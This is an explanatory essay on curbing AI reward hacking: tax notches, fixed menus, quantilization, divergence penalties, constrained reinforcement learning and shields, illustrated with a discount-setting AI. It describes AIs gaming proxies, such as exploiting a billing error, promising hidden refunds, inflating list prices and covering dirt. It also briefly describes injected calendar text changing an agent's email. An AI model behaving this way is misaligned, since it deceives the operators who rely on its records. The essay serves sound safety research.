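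Economists call such a threshold a notch and have measured how people and companies respond to it. The United States taxes cars that use a lot of fuel. *Car Notches* (Sallee and Slemrod, 2010) gives the example of a car rated at 14.5 miles per gallon, which is taxed $4,500, while one rated at 14.4 is taxed $5,400. Among models taxed from 1991 to 2009, 150 were rated just on the lower-tax side of a threshold and 99 just on the other side. A split this uneven would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times. Untaxed cars and light trucks showed no such pattern.

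Sallee and Slemrod found the same bunching where no tax was involved. Fuel economy labels show whole numbers, so 29.49 appears as 29 and 29.50 as 30, and unusually many cars had ratings just above the rounding point. Rounding a record can therefore create an incentive to manipulate it, even if the rounding was only meant to simplify the record.

Car makers can gain the last tenth of a mile per gallon with low-friction lubricants, panels under the car or reprogrammed gear changes. These save fuel, but often cost more than the saving is worth. The average tax notch was worth $800 per mile per gallon, but a car that crossed a tax threshold by improving a tenth of a mile per gallon earned its maker the equivalent of $8,000 per mile per gallon. If each extra mile per gallon is worth $800 to society, Sallee and Slemrod estimate that these late changes caused a net loss of $10.50 per taxed car,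 while a smooth tax would have produced a gain of $2.70.

*Behavioral Responses to Notches* (Kleven and Waseem, 2012) studied income tax in Pakistan, where crossing a threshold raised the tax rate on a person's entire income. For the self-employed, the rate rose by 2.5 percentage points at 300,000 rupees, so one more rupee of income could cost about 7,500 rupees in tax. Self-employed people bunched just below every threshold the study examined, and more of them did so where the jump in tax was larger. Wage earners, most of whom had their pay reported by their employers, bunched less, though their tax jumps were also smaller. When a reform removed a threshold for wage earners, the bunching there disappeared.

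Taxpayers in a range of incomes just above each threshold would keep more money if they earned less, but 50 to 80 per cent of the self-employed and about 90 per cent of wage earners in these ranges stayed there. Kleven and Waseem attribute this to inattention, misunderstanding and the difficulty of adjusting one's income. They estimate that without these obstacles, bunching would be two to five times as large among the self-employed and ten times as large among wage earners.

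A company can't use these studies to predict how often an AI would game a boundary. For that to happen, crossing the line must raise the AI's score, and the AI must be able to influence the record. Where both are true, the AI will probably respond more than taxpayers did, since an AI that learns from thousands of cases is unlikely to overlook a threshold. Its response may also be less useful. Car makers improved real cars, and about two thirds of the wage earners' response seems to have come from real changes in their earnings, but an AI may be able to change only the record.

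The best fix is to have someone else supply the number. If the AI must produce it, the company can borrow a rule from the American fuel tests. Car makers must report and average all valid tests, so they gain little by repeating a test until they like the result. The company can also count cases on each side of its thresholds, as Sallee and Slemrod did. If it finds 150 subscribers recorded at 50 per cent risk and 99 at 49 per cent, it should examine how the AI produces its estimates.

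### Blanks that the AI fills in

The company might let the AI send a message with each discount on the menu. If the AI writes the message, it could offer 10 per cent and promise to refund another 30 per cent later. The subscriber renews, and the record shows a permitted discount, although the AI has in effect offered a larger one that the company removed from the menu.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a similar gap in agents that settle on a plan before reading any untrusted text. A user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to their boss. The assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email, and fixes the boss's address in advance. Hidden instructions in a calendar entry can't add a step or change the recipient, but they can completely change what the email says.

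One of the paper's remedies limits what can go in the blank. Suppose an agent has to find this month's invoices and email them to the accounts department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it contains an invoice. At worst, a malicious file is counted as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by sending a real one.

If an agent uses one model to read and another to act, the acting model can also refer to the text by a label without seeing it. Ordinary software then inserts the text when it carries out the action. This protects the agent's later choices, but the recipient still receives whatever the text contains. The discount company's simplest fix is to write one message for each discount and let the AI fill in only the customer's name from the company's records.

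### Who writes the menu

If an AI or its developer can influence what the options are, limiting their number offers little protection. Under Osogami's proposal, developers define both the permitted actions and how to count them. A developer who counts "run a program" as one action can stay within a limit of 20 while the agent does thousands of things. Osogami argues that an agent isn't ready for use if its actions are too open-ended for anyone to ensure that each is safe. He also proposes that a regulator review the definitions, which would require the regulator to understand what every action can do.

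The meaning of an option can change even if its name stays the same. What a customer pays at "20 per cent off" depends on the list price. If the AI also sets that price, it can raise it from $100 to $103.31, take off 20 per cent and charge $82.65, which is a 17.35 per cent discount on the original price. It can reach almost any other price in the same way. The company can prevent this by fixing the list price or by defining the tiers in dollars.

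Manufacturers have similarly reshaped products to fit a favoured category. Sallee and Slemrod recount that when Chile taxed cars much more heavily than panel trucks, manufacturers soon offered panel trucks with glass windows and upholstered seats in the back. In Indonesia, lower taxes on motorcycles led to a three-wheeled motorcycle with benches for up to eight passengers. In Pakistan, Kleven and Waseem found that taxpayers shifted income to keep self-employment earnings just under half of their total, which qualified them for the lower rates for wage earners.

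A company can also put an exploit on its own menu without any interference from the AI. Suppose it tests all 5,001 discounts and keeps the four with the most recorded renewals. The billing error doubles the count at 17.35 per cent, so that discount would go onto the menu. Whoever chooses the options should judge them by something other than the score the AI optimizes, such as longer-term profit. The same person should approve any change to the menu or to the prices and records it depends on, and the AI should have no access to either.

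### Exploits that need no precision

The blanket discount remains available on any menu that contains a loss-making discount. A few crude actions were also enough to stop the cars on the slip road, hover the plane at the start of its level and impose the early epidemic restrictions. Even a single short answer can be enough. The Oracle that Armstrong and O'Rourke describe makes a share rise by naming it.

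Repairing the score is the best remedy for a broad exploit. If that isn't possible, a budget across many decisions can help even when a cap on each decision doesn't. Frankel (2011), in *Aligned Delegation*, gives the example of a school that lets a teacher give any grades as long as the class average is 3.0. A teacher who wants to raise everyone's grades cannot, and has no reason to depart from the school's wishes about which pupils should get higher grades.

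In the standard delegation case, fixing the average of the AI's choices works far better than capping each one. Suppose the AI sets discounts for 100 subscribers at once, always aims too high by the same amount, and has to keep the average at 0.5. It will then shift every discount by the same amount to bring the average to 0.5. The expected loss is 1/(12 × 100), or about 0.0008, however large the AI's bias is. With the best cap, the expected loss is 0.0023 for a bias of 0.05 and 0.0747 for a bias of 0.4. Frankel's *Delegating Multiple Decisions* (2016) shows that a ceiling on a weighted average can be the best possible rule when biases are constant, and that suitable caps across decisions come close to the ideal result when there are many independent decisions.

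A budget also changes the outcome for an AI that maximizes only renewals. In the earlier example with tiers of 0, 10 and 20 per cent, the AI could win 80 renewals by offering everyone 20 per cent off, which earned the company $400. If the discounts offered to all 100 subscribers can total no more than 500 percentage points, the AI can win 80 renewals only by offering each subscriber the smallest discount that works, which earns $1,500. With a budget of 400 points, the AI wins 75 renewals and the company earns $1,475. With 600, the AI can waste 100 points on subscribers who would have paid more, which costs the company up to $100. A company that is unsure of the right budget should therefore set it a little low.

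Fixing the average grade does not correct every kind of bias. A teacher who dislikes ranking students could still give everyone a B, and one who enjoys it could give many As and Ds. Frankel suggests fixing the spread of the grades as well. Neither limit would stop the discount AI from charging loyal subscribers full price.

### What fewer options change

Suppose the company reduces the AI's choices from five evenly spaced discounts to two:

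| | 0, 2.5, 5, 7.5 or 10% | 0 or 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of possible averages over 20 decisions | 0.125 points | 0.5 points |
| Possible sequences of 20 decisions | 9.5 × 10¹³ | About 1 million |
| Boundaries between tiers | 4 | 1 |
| Change in discount at each boundary | 2.5 points | 10 points |

The coarser set narrows the first two loopholes, averaging and sequences, but they widen again as the AI makes more decisions. With two discounts, it can reach averages 0.125 points apart after 80 decisions, and it has more than 9.5 × 10¹³ possible sequences after 47. Gaming at boundaries may become more or less of a problem. There are fewer boundaries for a case to be near, but crossing one gains four times as much, and Pakistani taxpayers bunched more where the jump was larger.

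The other three loopholes are unaffected. The AI can still promise a refund in a free-text message, an AI that sets the list price can still charge almost any price, and customers still renew most often when offered the largest discount on the menu.

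## Quantilization and other mild optimization

An AI limited to a fixed menu of actions still chooses the one that scores highest. Mild optimization leaves the available actions unchanged but limits how hard the AI optimizes the score. The best-known example is Taylor's quantilizer, which has a guarantee that a fixed menu lacks.

### The quantilizer's guarantee

Because a quantilizer picks at random from the best-scoring fraction q of its base distribution, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was there. The guarantee follows from this limit. Let D(a) be the probability of action a in the base distribution, Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer, and c(a) its cost, meaning the harm that the proxy misses. If no cost is negative, then

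Σ Q(a) c(a) ≤ Σ (D(a)/q) c(a) = (1/q) × Σ D(a) c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times the base distribution's. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and q is 0.01, the risk is at most 1 per cent, and it is that high only if every harmful action scores in the top hundredth. The company doesn't need to know which actions are harmful or what is wrong with the score.

MIRI reports that Taylor also proved quantilization optimal among strategies with this kind of limit on cost. To see why, suppose a rule may make no action more than ten times as likely as it is under the base distribution. To get the highest average score, the rule should multiply the probability of the best-scoring action by ten, then that of the next best, and so on until the probabilities add up to one. These actions make up the top tenth of the base distribution, so the rule is a quantilizer with q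 = 0.1.

The table applies this to the discount company, with invented figures for how often its staff used to offer each discount.

| Discount | Renewals counted per 100 offers | Profit per 100 offers | Staff | q = 0.5 | q = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.35% | 156 | $600 | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.1% |
| 30% | 86 | −$430 | 0.99% | 1.98% | 9.9% |
| 20% | 80 | $400 | 14% | 28% | 90% |
| 10% | 70 | $1,050 | 35% | 70% | 0% |
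| 0% | 40 | $1,000 | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| Average profit per 100 offers | | | $919 | $839 | $318 |

With q = 0.1, the AI's offers lose money ten times as often as the staff's did, the most the bound allows. The AI hardly ever triggers the billing error, and it never offers 50 per cent, because the staff never did. But it earns much less than they did. Large discounts score too highly across the whole range, so lowering q makes them more common. The guarantee limits how much worse than the staff the AI can do, but it doesn't ensure any improvement.

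The guarantee also requires that no hidden cost be negative, and this can fail because a score can miss benefits as well as harms. Suppose half of the staff's offers come with a friendly phone call, which earns $1 of goodwill that the score doesn't count, and half come with a pushy one, which loses $1. The average hidden cost is zero, so the bound, 1/q times that average, is also zero. But if pushy calls win more renewals, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 makes only pushy calls and loses $1 on each. Carey extends the guarantee to cases like this by showing that if the hidden benefit of an action is never more than c, the bound on the loss rises by c(1 − q)/q, which here equals the $1 lost per call.

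Carey shows that copying the base distribution exactly is the only policy with any guarantee if hidden benefits and harms are both unlimited. If hidden harms have a limit but hidden benefits don't, the best guarantee comes from either copying the base distribution or optimizing fully, and a quantilizer in between does worse than one of them.

### A menu drawn at random

Quantilizing is closely related to choosing the highest-scoring option from a menu of N random draws from the base distribution. The chosen option can't do more harm than all N options combined, and their combined harm averages N times the base distribution's expected harm. Choosing the best of 100 options therefore has the same bound on expected harm as a quantilizer with q = 0.01. If 1 action in 10,000 is harmful and always scores highest, the risk of choosing a harmful action from the menu is 1 − 0.9999¹⁰⁰, or 0.995 per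 cent, compared with 1 per cent for the quantilizer.

The quantilizer gets slightly better scores for that risk because it always picks from the top 1 per cent, while the best of 100 random options falls outside the top 1 per cent about 37 per cent of the time. But taking the best of 100 is easier, because the AI can compare the samples without knowing where the top 1 per cent begins. Drawing more options makes the winning score more misleading, as the optimizer's curse predicts.

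A fixed menu has no such bound. If its highest-scoring item is harmful, the AI chooses that item every time, even if people almost never chose it. But if the menu contains no harmful items, the risk is zero. A quantilizer achieves this only if harmful actions are absent from its base distribution or score too low to be sampled.

The company could also draw 100 options once and reuse them for every decision. As with a randomly placed grid, the average risk is the same as with fresh draws, but either every choice is harmful or none is. Over 1,000 decisions, a single draw has a 1 per cent chance of leading to 1,000 harmful choices and otherwise leads to none, while fresh draws almost certainly lead to a few, about 10 on average. If one harmful choice would ruin the company, it should draw once. If the harm is small but hard to notice, fresh draws at least keep it rare.

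### Ten steps in a row

The guarantee becomes much weaker when harm depends on a combination of actions. Suppose staff decide each month whether to give a subscriber that month free, they do so one time in ten, and a free month scores higher than anything else they do. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 then gives every month free. If the staff's choices are independent, they would give ten free months in a row only once in 10 billion times, but the quantilizer does it every time. Each step can become ten times as likely, so a sequence of ten steps can become 10¹⁰ times as likely. MIRI also lists repeated games among the situations where ordinary quantilizers behave poorly.

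If each action does its harm separately, the risks only add up. At q = 0.1, ten decisions that each carry a base risk of 1 in 10,000 have a total risk of at most 1 per cent.

The AI could instead draw whole ten-month plans from the base distribution and pick from the best tenth of them. That brings the bound back to 10, however much the months interact. But a plan in the top tenth of what the staff would do may be only a little better than usual. q would have to be about one in 10 billion to reach plans in which all ten steps are in the top tenth, and the bound would then be as weak as before.

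### Where the base distribution comes from

If the base distribution reflects what people usually do, bizarre strategies have a low probability. In MIRI's example, an AI that has to reduce cancer rates could succeed by increasing deaths from another disease. A quantilizer is unlikely to choose this strategy if it is very improbable under the base distribution, even though it would score well.

MIRI uses the same reasoning to answer an objection to satisficing, which means accepting any option that is good enough. The objection is that a satisficing AI might build a maximizing AI, since that is a very effective way to reach the target. A quantilizer would rarely build a maximizing AI if people rarely build them.

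All this depends on getting very small probabilities right. Suppose people take some harmful action once in a million times, but a model of their behaviour puts it at once in a thousand. At q = 0.01, the bound rises from 0.01 per cent to 10 per cent. A company's ordinary records can't show which figure is right, because estimating a one-in-a-million event would take several million of them. The base distribution also limits what the AI can achieve, since the AI can never choose an action that has zero probability in it. MIRI adds that quantilizers do badly when ordinary actions tend to have very high or very low expected value.

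Carey tested quantilizers in three simulations by training them to imitate the best-scoring fraction of human demonstrations. In one, the AI controlled a hopping robot. The true objective was to keep going and cover distance, but the proxy was how far the robot leaned forward. An AI that optimized the proxy fell over. In another, the AI played pinball and could raise its score by trapping the ball between two bumpers. The third involved a car between two hills.

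The quantilizers did better than full optimization in all three simulations. With q = 0.01, the hopping robot also did much better than plain imitation of all the demonstrations, but larger values of q brought little improvement. In the other two simulations, the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The theory provides a guarantee only for pinball. Carey points out that the AIs had only samples from the base distribution and only approximated a true quantilizer.

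### When good options outnumber bad ones

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, replace the trusted base distribution with the assumption that only a few of the states an AI can visit are "corrupt", meaning that the reward it observes there differs from the true reward. For example, a household robot might discover that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor. Their quantilizing agent visits every state, picks one at random from those whose observed reward is above a threshold, and stays there.

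Suppose rewards run from 0 to 1, at most 1 state in 1,000 is corrupt, and at most 30 per cent of states have a true reward below 0.3, at most 50 per cent below 0.5, and so on for every other level. With a threshold of 0.968, at least 3.2 per cent of states qualify, so at most about 3.2 per cent of the qualifying states are corrupt. The agent therefore has at least a 96.8 per cent chance of a true reward of at least 0.968, which makes its average true reward at least about 0.94. Raising the threshold would admit fewer good states, and lowering it would admit poorer ones.

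Everitt and colleagues tested quantilization on a grid of 25 tiles. One corrupt tile had an observed reward of 1 but a true reward of 0, and either one, two or four goal tiles had a true reward of 0.9 each. The table gives the average true reward after a million steps.

| Goal tiles | Standard learner | Learner with more random choices | Quantilizing, threshold 0.2 | Quantilizing, threshold 0.8 |
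|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.38 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.03 | 0.07 | 0.59 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

Quantilizing helped most when there were several goal tiles. Its results varied widely between runs, as expected of an agent that picks one tile and stays on it. With four goal tiles and one corrupt tile, an agent choosing uniformly at random would pick the corrupt tile in one run out of five on average.

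Adding randomness alone helped very little. If a hundred actions lead to a corrupt state and only one leads to a good state, an AI that acts at random will usually reach the corrupt one. Picking at random from the best-scoring policies can fail in the same way, because they may all get their reward from the same corrupt state. A company that quantilized over the wording of an AI's requests would have this problem if thousands of wordings triggered the same billing error. To address this, Everitt and colleagues have the agent choose among policies that get their rewards from different states.

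The racing boat that went round in circles scored only about 20 per cent more than a winning boat. Everitt and colleagues estimate that a quantilizing agent could choose from many winning routes if it gave up about that much of its score. Quantilization works only if the exploit is rarer than the good alternatives, so it may not prevent loss-making discounts, which are not rare.

### How much a safe score must specify

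Mild optimization would be unnecessary if designers could write a score that was safe to maximize. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) give conditions under which writing such a score takes an impractical amount of information. They consider scores that the designer fixes in advance and that depend only on outcomes, not on how the AI brings them about. They also assume that the AI can find the policy that maximizes the score.

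Under one definition, a result is catastrophic if its value falls below a threshold between two baselines. The upper baseline is the best a policy can do without any information about the world or the designer's wishes. An untrained robot, for example, falls over and does neither good nor harm. The lower baseline is the result of skilfully maximizing an arbitrary score, which may rearrange the world in ways nobody wants.

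If 1 outcome in 1,000 is safe, it takes about 10 bits to identify one. But the AI may be unable to bring that outcome about, so the designer has to supply alternatives. If the AI can attain only one outcome in a million, the list needs roughly a million safe outcomes, which takes about 10 million bits. The paper's theorem has the same form:

bits needed ≥ K/p.

A capable AI could bring about each outcome with some average probability across the environments it might face, and p is the highest of these averages. K grows as the value of maximizing an arbitrary score falls below the safety threshold. If the threshold is 0.5 and that value, with an allowance for its variability, is 0.001, then K is about 4 bits. If p is one in a billion, the score must contain at least 4 billion bits of information about what the designer wants, or about 500 megabytes. Marklund and colleagues expect real cases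 to require far more. For an AI that maintains a company's software, they suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that the list might need millions or billions of outcomes.

The theorem assumes that knowing the value of one outcome tells you nothing about the value of any other. Human preferences are more regular, since someone who dislikes one blackout will dislike nearly all of them. A second theorem allows groups of outcomes to share a value. Marklund and colleagues argue that this may not help much, because similar outcomes are often attainable or unattainable together, so the designer may need as many groups as there are outcomes. They leave other kinds of regularity for later work. The result is a serious warning about AIs with very wide scope, but it doesn't rule out the discount company repairing its score.

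Marklund and colleagues also prove a result they call Goldilocks' Law, which says that a suitably limited AI can do better than the upper baseline. However few bits the designer can supply, some score within that limit, optimized to the right degree, beats the best uninformed policy. The result requires only that some of the best uninformed policies sometimes turn out better than others. Their AI starts with equal probabilities for those policies, multiplies each probability by e^(λ × score), where λ is the optimization pressure, and then rescales them to add up to one.

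Suppose half of all options score 0 and are worth 0, and nearly all the rest score 1 and are worth 1. One option in a million scores 10 and is worth −100.

| Optimization pressure, λ | Average true value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 |
| 0.5 | 0.61 |
| 1 | −0.45 |
| 2 | −99 |

Light pressure helps because it favours the many good options, while the bad one remains very rare. The theorem doesn't determine how much pressure is right, and the gain may be tiny. In this example, a quantilizer with q = 0.5 averages almost 1, because it can't make the bad option more than twice as likely. The exponential rule makes the bad option far more likely as λ rises, so a designer using that rule needs a good way to choose λ.

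### Stopping before the harm begins

One way to limit optimization is to stop training early. Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024), in *Goodhart’s Law in Reinforcement Learning*, tested how often this might help in a wide range of small artificial environments. In 19.3 per cent of their experiments, the true reward rose and then fell as the AI optimized the proxy harder.

Their explanation is geometric. Each policy is a point whose coordinates record how often it takes each action in each situation, and the proxy and the true objective are directions in the same space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it reaches the edge of the set of possible policies, and then along the edge. Each time it reaches another edge and turns, it may start moving away from the true objective.

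Suppose the designer knows that the directions of the proxy and the true objective are at most θ degrees apart. If training moves at an angle of φ degrees to the proxy, it could be moving at as much as φ + θ degrees to the true objective, so the true reward may fall once φ + θ exceeds 90. The designer can measure φ because the proxy rises at a fraction cos φ of its greatest possible rate, and φ + θ exceeds 90 exactly when cos φ is less than sin θ. Training should therefore stop when the proxy's gain per unit of movement falls below sin θ times its greatest possible rate. This threshold is half the greatest possible rate for θ = 30 degrees and about 17 per cent of it for θ = 10 degrees.

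The rule prevented the fall in true reward in every experiment, but it gave up between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of environment. It lost this reward because it stops as soon as any true objective within an angle θ of the proxy might decrease. If the actual angle is larger than the designer thinks, the rule may give no protection at all.

The discount company would face a similar choice if it raised its blanket discount step by step. Going from 0 to 10 per cent adds 30 renewals, going to 20 per cent adds another 10, and going to 30 per cent adds another 6. If the company stops when the next step would add fewer than 15 renewals, it stays at 10 per cent and earns $1,050. With a threshold of 8, it stops at 20 per cent and earns $400. To choose between these rules, the company needs some idea of what discounts cost. If it has a good estimate,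 it can include that cost in the score.

### Staying close to a base policy

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, calculate how far an AI can safely move from a base policy, such as a model of ordinary human driving. They assume that the proxy and the true reward have a correlation r in the situations and actions that arise under the base policy. Elsewhere the two may differ by any amount. With gains measured in standard deviations under the base policy, they prove that

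true gain ≥ (1/r) × (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)).

Here χ² (chi-squared) measures how far the new policy has moved. It is the ratio of each situation-action pair's new frequency to its old frequency, averaged over what the AI now does, minus 1. For a single decision, a quantilizer's χ² is 1/q − 1.

Suppose the correlation is 0.8 and the scores follow a bell curve. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 gains 0.80 on the proxy and has a χ² of 1, so its true gain is at least (0.80 − 0.6)/0.8, or 0.25. With q = 0.1, the proxy gain rises to 1.75, but χ² rises to 9 and the bound falls just below zero. Unlike Taylor's guarantee, this bound can ensure an improvement, provided the designer knows the correlation and the AI doesn't move too far.

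Companies that train language models already penalize them for moving away from their starting model, but the usual penalty compares the actions chosen in each situation. Laidlaw and colleagues argue that this isn't enough when an AI makes many decisions in a row. In their version of the blood glucose simulation, the true objective is the patient's health, while the proxy rewards saving money on insulin. An AI can keep each dose close to what the base policy would give, but slightly lower, until the patient's glucose is far outside the healthy range. Penalizing unusual situations discourages this, because the base policy rarely leads to such glucose levels.

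The table gives each method's true reward (higher is better). Each penalty column shows the best result among the versions that Laidlaw and colleagues tried.

| Task | Base policy | No penalty | Penalty on unusual actions | Penalty on unusual situations | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.4 | −1.29 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Epidemic | −12.3 | −29.6 | −12.2 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
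| Blood glucose (thousands) | −72.6 | −599 | −73.4 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Watering tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 9.17 | 8.54 |
| Language model | 16.4 | 9.16 | 16.9 | Same as for actions | Not tested |

The penalty on unusual situations prevented the collapse in all four simulations with repeated decisions, and in the glucose simulation it recovered most of the possible gain. It recovered much less in the epidemic simulation, perhaps because good policies there are too different from the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty using the true reward, which a designer who needs a proxy wouldn't have.

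The form of the penalty also matters. The KL divergence, which is commonly used for language models, grows slowly as an action becomes many times more likely than before. It leads to the exponential rule in the example above, which let a one-in-a-million option dominate. The χ² penalty grows much faster. For the language model, it gave a true reward of 16.9, compared with 16.8 for the KL penalty.

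Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, build on this method by training the AI against the worst reward that has the assumed correlation with the proxy. They derive that worst case exactly, so their bound is slightly tighter. For the quantilizer with q = 0.5, it guarantees a true gain of 0.28 instead of 0.25. In their experiments, the new method did better than the older one in the worst case and remained competitive on the true reward.

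They also found a practical weakness in the older method, which uses a separate neural network to estimate how unusual each situation is. This network had too little training, so the AI still entered some situations that the base policy never reaches, where a correlation measured under the base policy gives no information about the reward. Training the network for longer reduced the problem. But Liu and colleagues know of no principled way to choose the correlation when the true reward is unknown, and their best settings ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for blood glucose.

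### Aiming for enough

A satisficing AI stops looking once it finds an option that meets a target. If the discount company asks for at least 70 renewals, a 10 per cent discount for everyone meets the target and earns $1,050. But the billing error and the 50 per cent discount also meet it, and the target gives the AI no reason to favour the better choice.

An aspiration-based agent aims to hit a target rather than exceed it. If the company asks for exactly 70 renewals on average, the AI has no reason to offer everyone a 50 per cent discount. However, it could also reach 70 by offering that discount to 58 per cent of subscribers and nothing to the others, which loses about $900. The designer therefore needs a separate rule for choosing among the ways of reaching the target, such as preferring what staff usually do or keeping the total discount as small as possible. A modest target leaves more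 ways to succeed, so the AI can be strict about safety when it chooses among them.

### What the designer has to know

Each method requires a different piece of knowledge, and each fails in its own way when that knowledge is wrong.

| Method | What the designer must supply | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Quantilizer, or best of N random options | A base distribution in which harm is very rare | The base makes harm too likely, or the harm takes several steps |
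| Early stopping | A limit on how far the proxy's direction is from the true objective's | The actual difference is larger |
| Closeness to a base policy | A base policy, and the proxy's correlation with the true reward under it | The correlation is lower, or the AI reaches situations the base policy never does |
| Satisficing or aspirations | A target, and a rule for choosing among ways to reach it | The AI reaches the target in a harmful way |
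| Fixed menu | A list with no harmful options | A harmful option scores highest, so the AI always picks it |

A company that has just launched a product has no past discounts from which to build a base distribution, but its staff can still write and check a menu of discounts. For a company with years of sales records and thousands of possible offers, quantilizing is easier than inspecting every offer.

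A company that can both restrict the AI's options and use a quantilizer gains from doing both. Suppose it limits the AI to offers of 0, 10 and 20 per cent, and counts its staff's rare offers of 17.35 and 30 per cent as 20 per cent. An AI that maximizes renewals with these options offers everyone 20 per cent and earns $400 per 100 offers. A quantilizer with q = 0.5 offers 10 per cent to 70 per cent of subscribers and 20 per cent to the rest. It earns $855 per 100 offers, and none of its offers loses money.

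## Rules that forbid actions

A company that knows which actions are dangerous can forbid those and let the AI choose among the rest. If the discount company bans 17.35 per cent, the AI still has 5,000 other discounts. The four-item menu removes 4,997 discounts, nearly all of them harmless, but the company doesn't need to know which ones are dangerous.

The menu also bans every action that isn't on it, including those nobody thought about, which a ban on named actions would leave available. For example, the billing error also occurs at a few discounts below 17.35 per cent. If the company bans only 17.35 per cent, the AI may move to one of these, and its renewals will still count twice.

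Designers can build a rule into the AI's training, into software that checks its actions, or into written instructions.

### Limits on average cost

In constrained reinforcement learning, the AI has a cost to keep down as well as a score to raise. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, write the standard problem as

maximize J_R(π) subject to J_C(π) ≤ d,

where π is the policy, J_R its expected total reward, J_C its expected total cost and d the budget. The designer decides what counts as a cost, such as each moment a robot spends in a hazardous area.

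A common way to solve this is to turn the limit into a price, λ. The AI then maximizes the Lagrangian,

J_R(π) − λ × (J_C(π) − d),

while λ rises whenever the average cost is over budget and falls, though never below zero, when it is under.

Suppose that 40 of the company's subscribers renew at full price, 30 need a 10 per cent discount and 10 need 20, as before, and that the discounts it offers may total at most 400 percentage points. The AI earns 1 for each renewal and loses λ for each point of discount. If λ is 0.02, the penalty for a 20 per cent discount is 0.4, so the AI wins all 80 renewals and uses 500 points. If λ is 0.07, the penalty is 1.4, more than a renewal earns, so the AI offers nothing above 10 per cent and uses 300 points. λ settles at 0.05, where the penalty for a 20 per cent discount equals what the renewal earns, and the AI can meet the budget by offering that discount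 to five of the ten people who need it. This λ is also called a shadow price, and it means that one more point of budget would bring in a twentieth of a renewal.

The limit applies only to the average cost. In Tetteh and Fleming's example, a policy has a cost of 0 in 90 of its 100 runs and a cost of 100 in the other ten. Its average cost is 10, well within a budget of 25, even though one run in ten has a cost of four times the budget.

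They found much worse results in practice when they tested five standard algorithms on simulated navigation tasks with a budget of 25. The worst tenth of runs averaged between 4.4 and 18.2 times that budget. The average across all runs also exceeded the budget in eight of the nine combinations of algorithm and task they report. In the ninth, the overall average was 19, but the worst tenth averaged 139 and the algorithm barely did its task.

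Stricter penalties, including those aimed at the worst runs, didn't solve this where hazards were dense. The AI stopped doing anything useful before its worst runs came within budget. In simulated running tasks with a speed limit, similar methods kept the worst runs within budget and the AI still ran well. Tetteh and Fleming suggest this is because runs that are both safe and successful are common in the running tasks and rare in the navigation tasks. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that an AI may also exceed its budget during training, while λ is still adjusting.

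### A robot that hides dirt

A cost limit can remove an exploit only if the designer's definition of cost includes it. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tests a cost limit on a simulated robot in a room of 25 cells, four of them dirty and one holding a bin. The robot can move in four directions, vacuum, or cover dirt with a rug. The true objective is to deliver dirt to the bin, but the proxy counts the cells that look clean to a sensor. The robot can therefore raise the proxy by covering dirt, or by vacuuming it up and never delivering it.

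An agent trained on the proxy alone delivered nothing and covered dirt twice. Osei then trained a second agent that lost 2 points each time it covered dirt and 2 points if it was still carrying dirt when the run ended. This agent covered no dirt and delivered two of the four pieces. Both agents ended with 23 of a possible 24 cells looking clean, so they scored the same on the proxy.

In this room, the penalized events account exactly for the gap between the proxy and the true objective. Each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view is in the bin, under a rug or inside the robot, so

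gain in proxy = pieces delivered + penalized events.

If a designer allows at most K penalized events, the number of deliveries can fall short of the proxy's gain by no more than K. Removing the "cover" action would set K to 1, since the robot can carry only one piece at a time. Osei hasn't yet tested such a hard limit.

The experiment is weak evidence that penalties are enough by themselves. The second agent trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. In an earlier version of the method, new experience gradually overwrote those demonstrations, and the agent's true performance fell back towards the first agent's. Osei writes that the final agent abandoned no dirt, but its recorded cost of 1 means that it was still carrying a piece at the end. All the training used a single room layout.

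Coarser actions would not have helped here, because the robot had only six actions and one of them was covering dirt. The penalties helped because Osei knew in advance both ways the robot could cheat.

### Blocking actions at run time

A shield is a program that checks each action before it takes effect. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes two places to put one. The shield can act before the AI chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions (also called action masking), or afterward, by replacing the AI's choice only if it is unsafe. Both designs aim to interfere as little as possible.

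A shield has to account for later steps, because an action that breaks no rule today can make a breach unavoidable later. Suppose the discount company has promised never to raise anyone's price by more than $10 a year, and also requires every subscriber to pay at least $85 by the third year. A 40 per cent discount in the first year breaks neither rule at the time, but it sets the price at $60, which can rise to only $80 by the third year. The shield must therefore block every first-year discount above 35 per cent. The AI can still choose any of the 3,501 discounts from 0 to 35 per cent, including 17.35 per cent.

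To build a shield, designers need an exact statement of what must not happen and a model of how the environment can respond to each action. Software then finds the situations from which the environment could force a breach and blocks actions that lead to them. The guarantee depends on the model's accuracy. If the designers of the company's shield don't know about the billing error, their model won't include it and the shield can't guard against it.

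A classical shield can also be too strict, because it blocks any action that might lead to a forbidden outcome, however small the probability. This can rule out most of an AI's actions. Designers can choose to accept some risk instead, but Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) prove in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* that no shield can always keep the risk below a chosen limit without restricting any safe policy.

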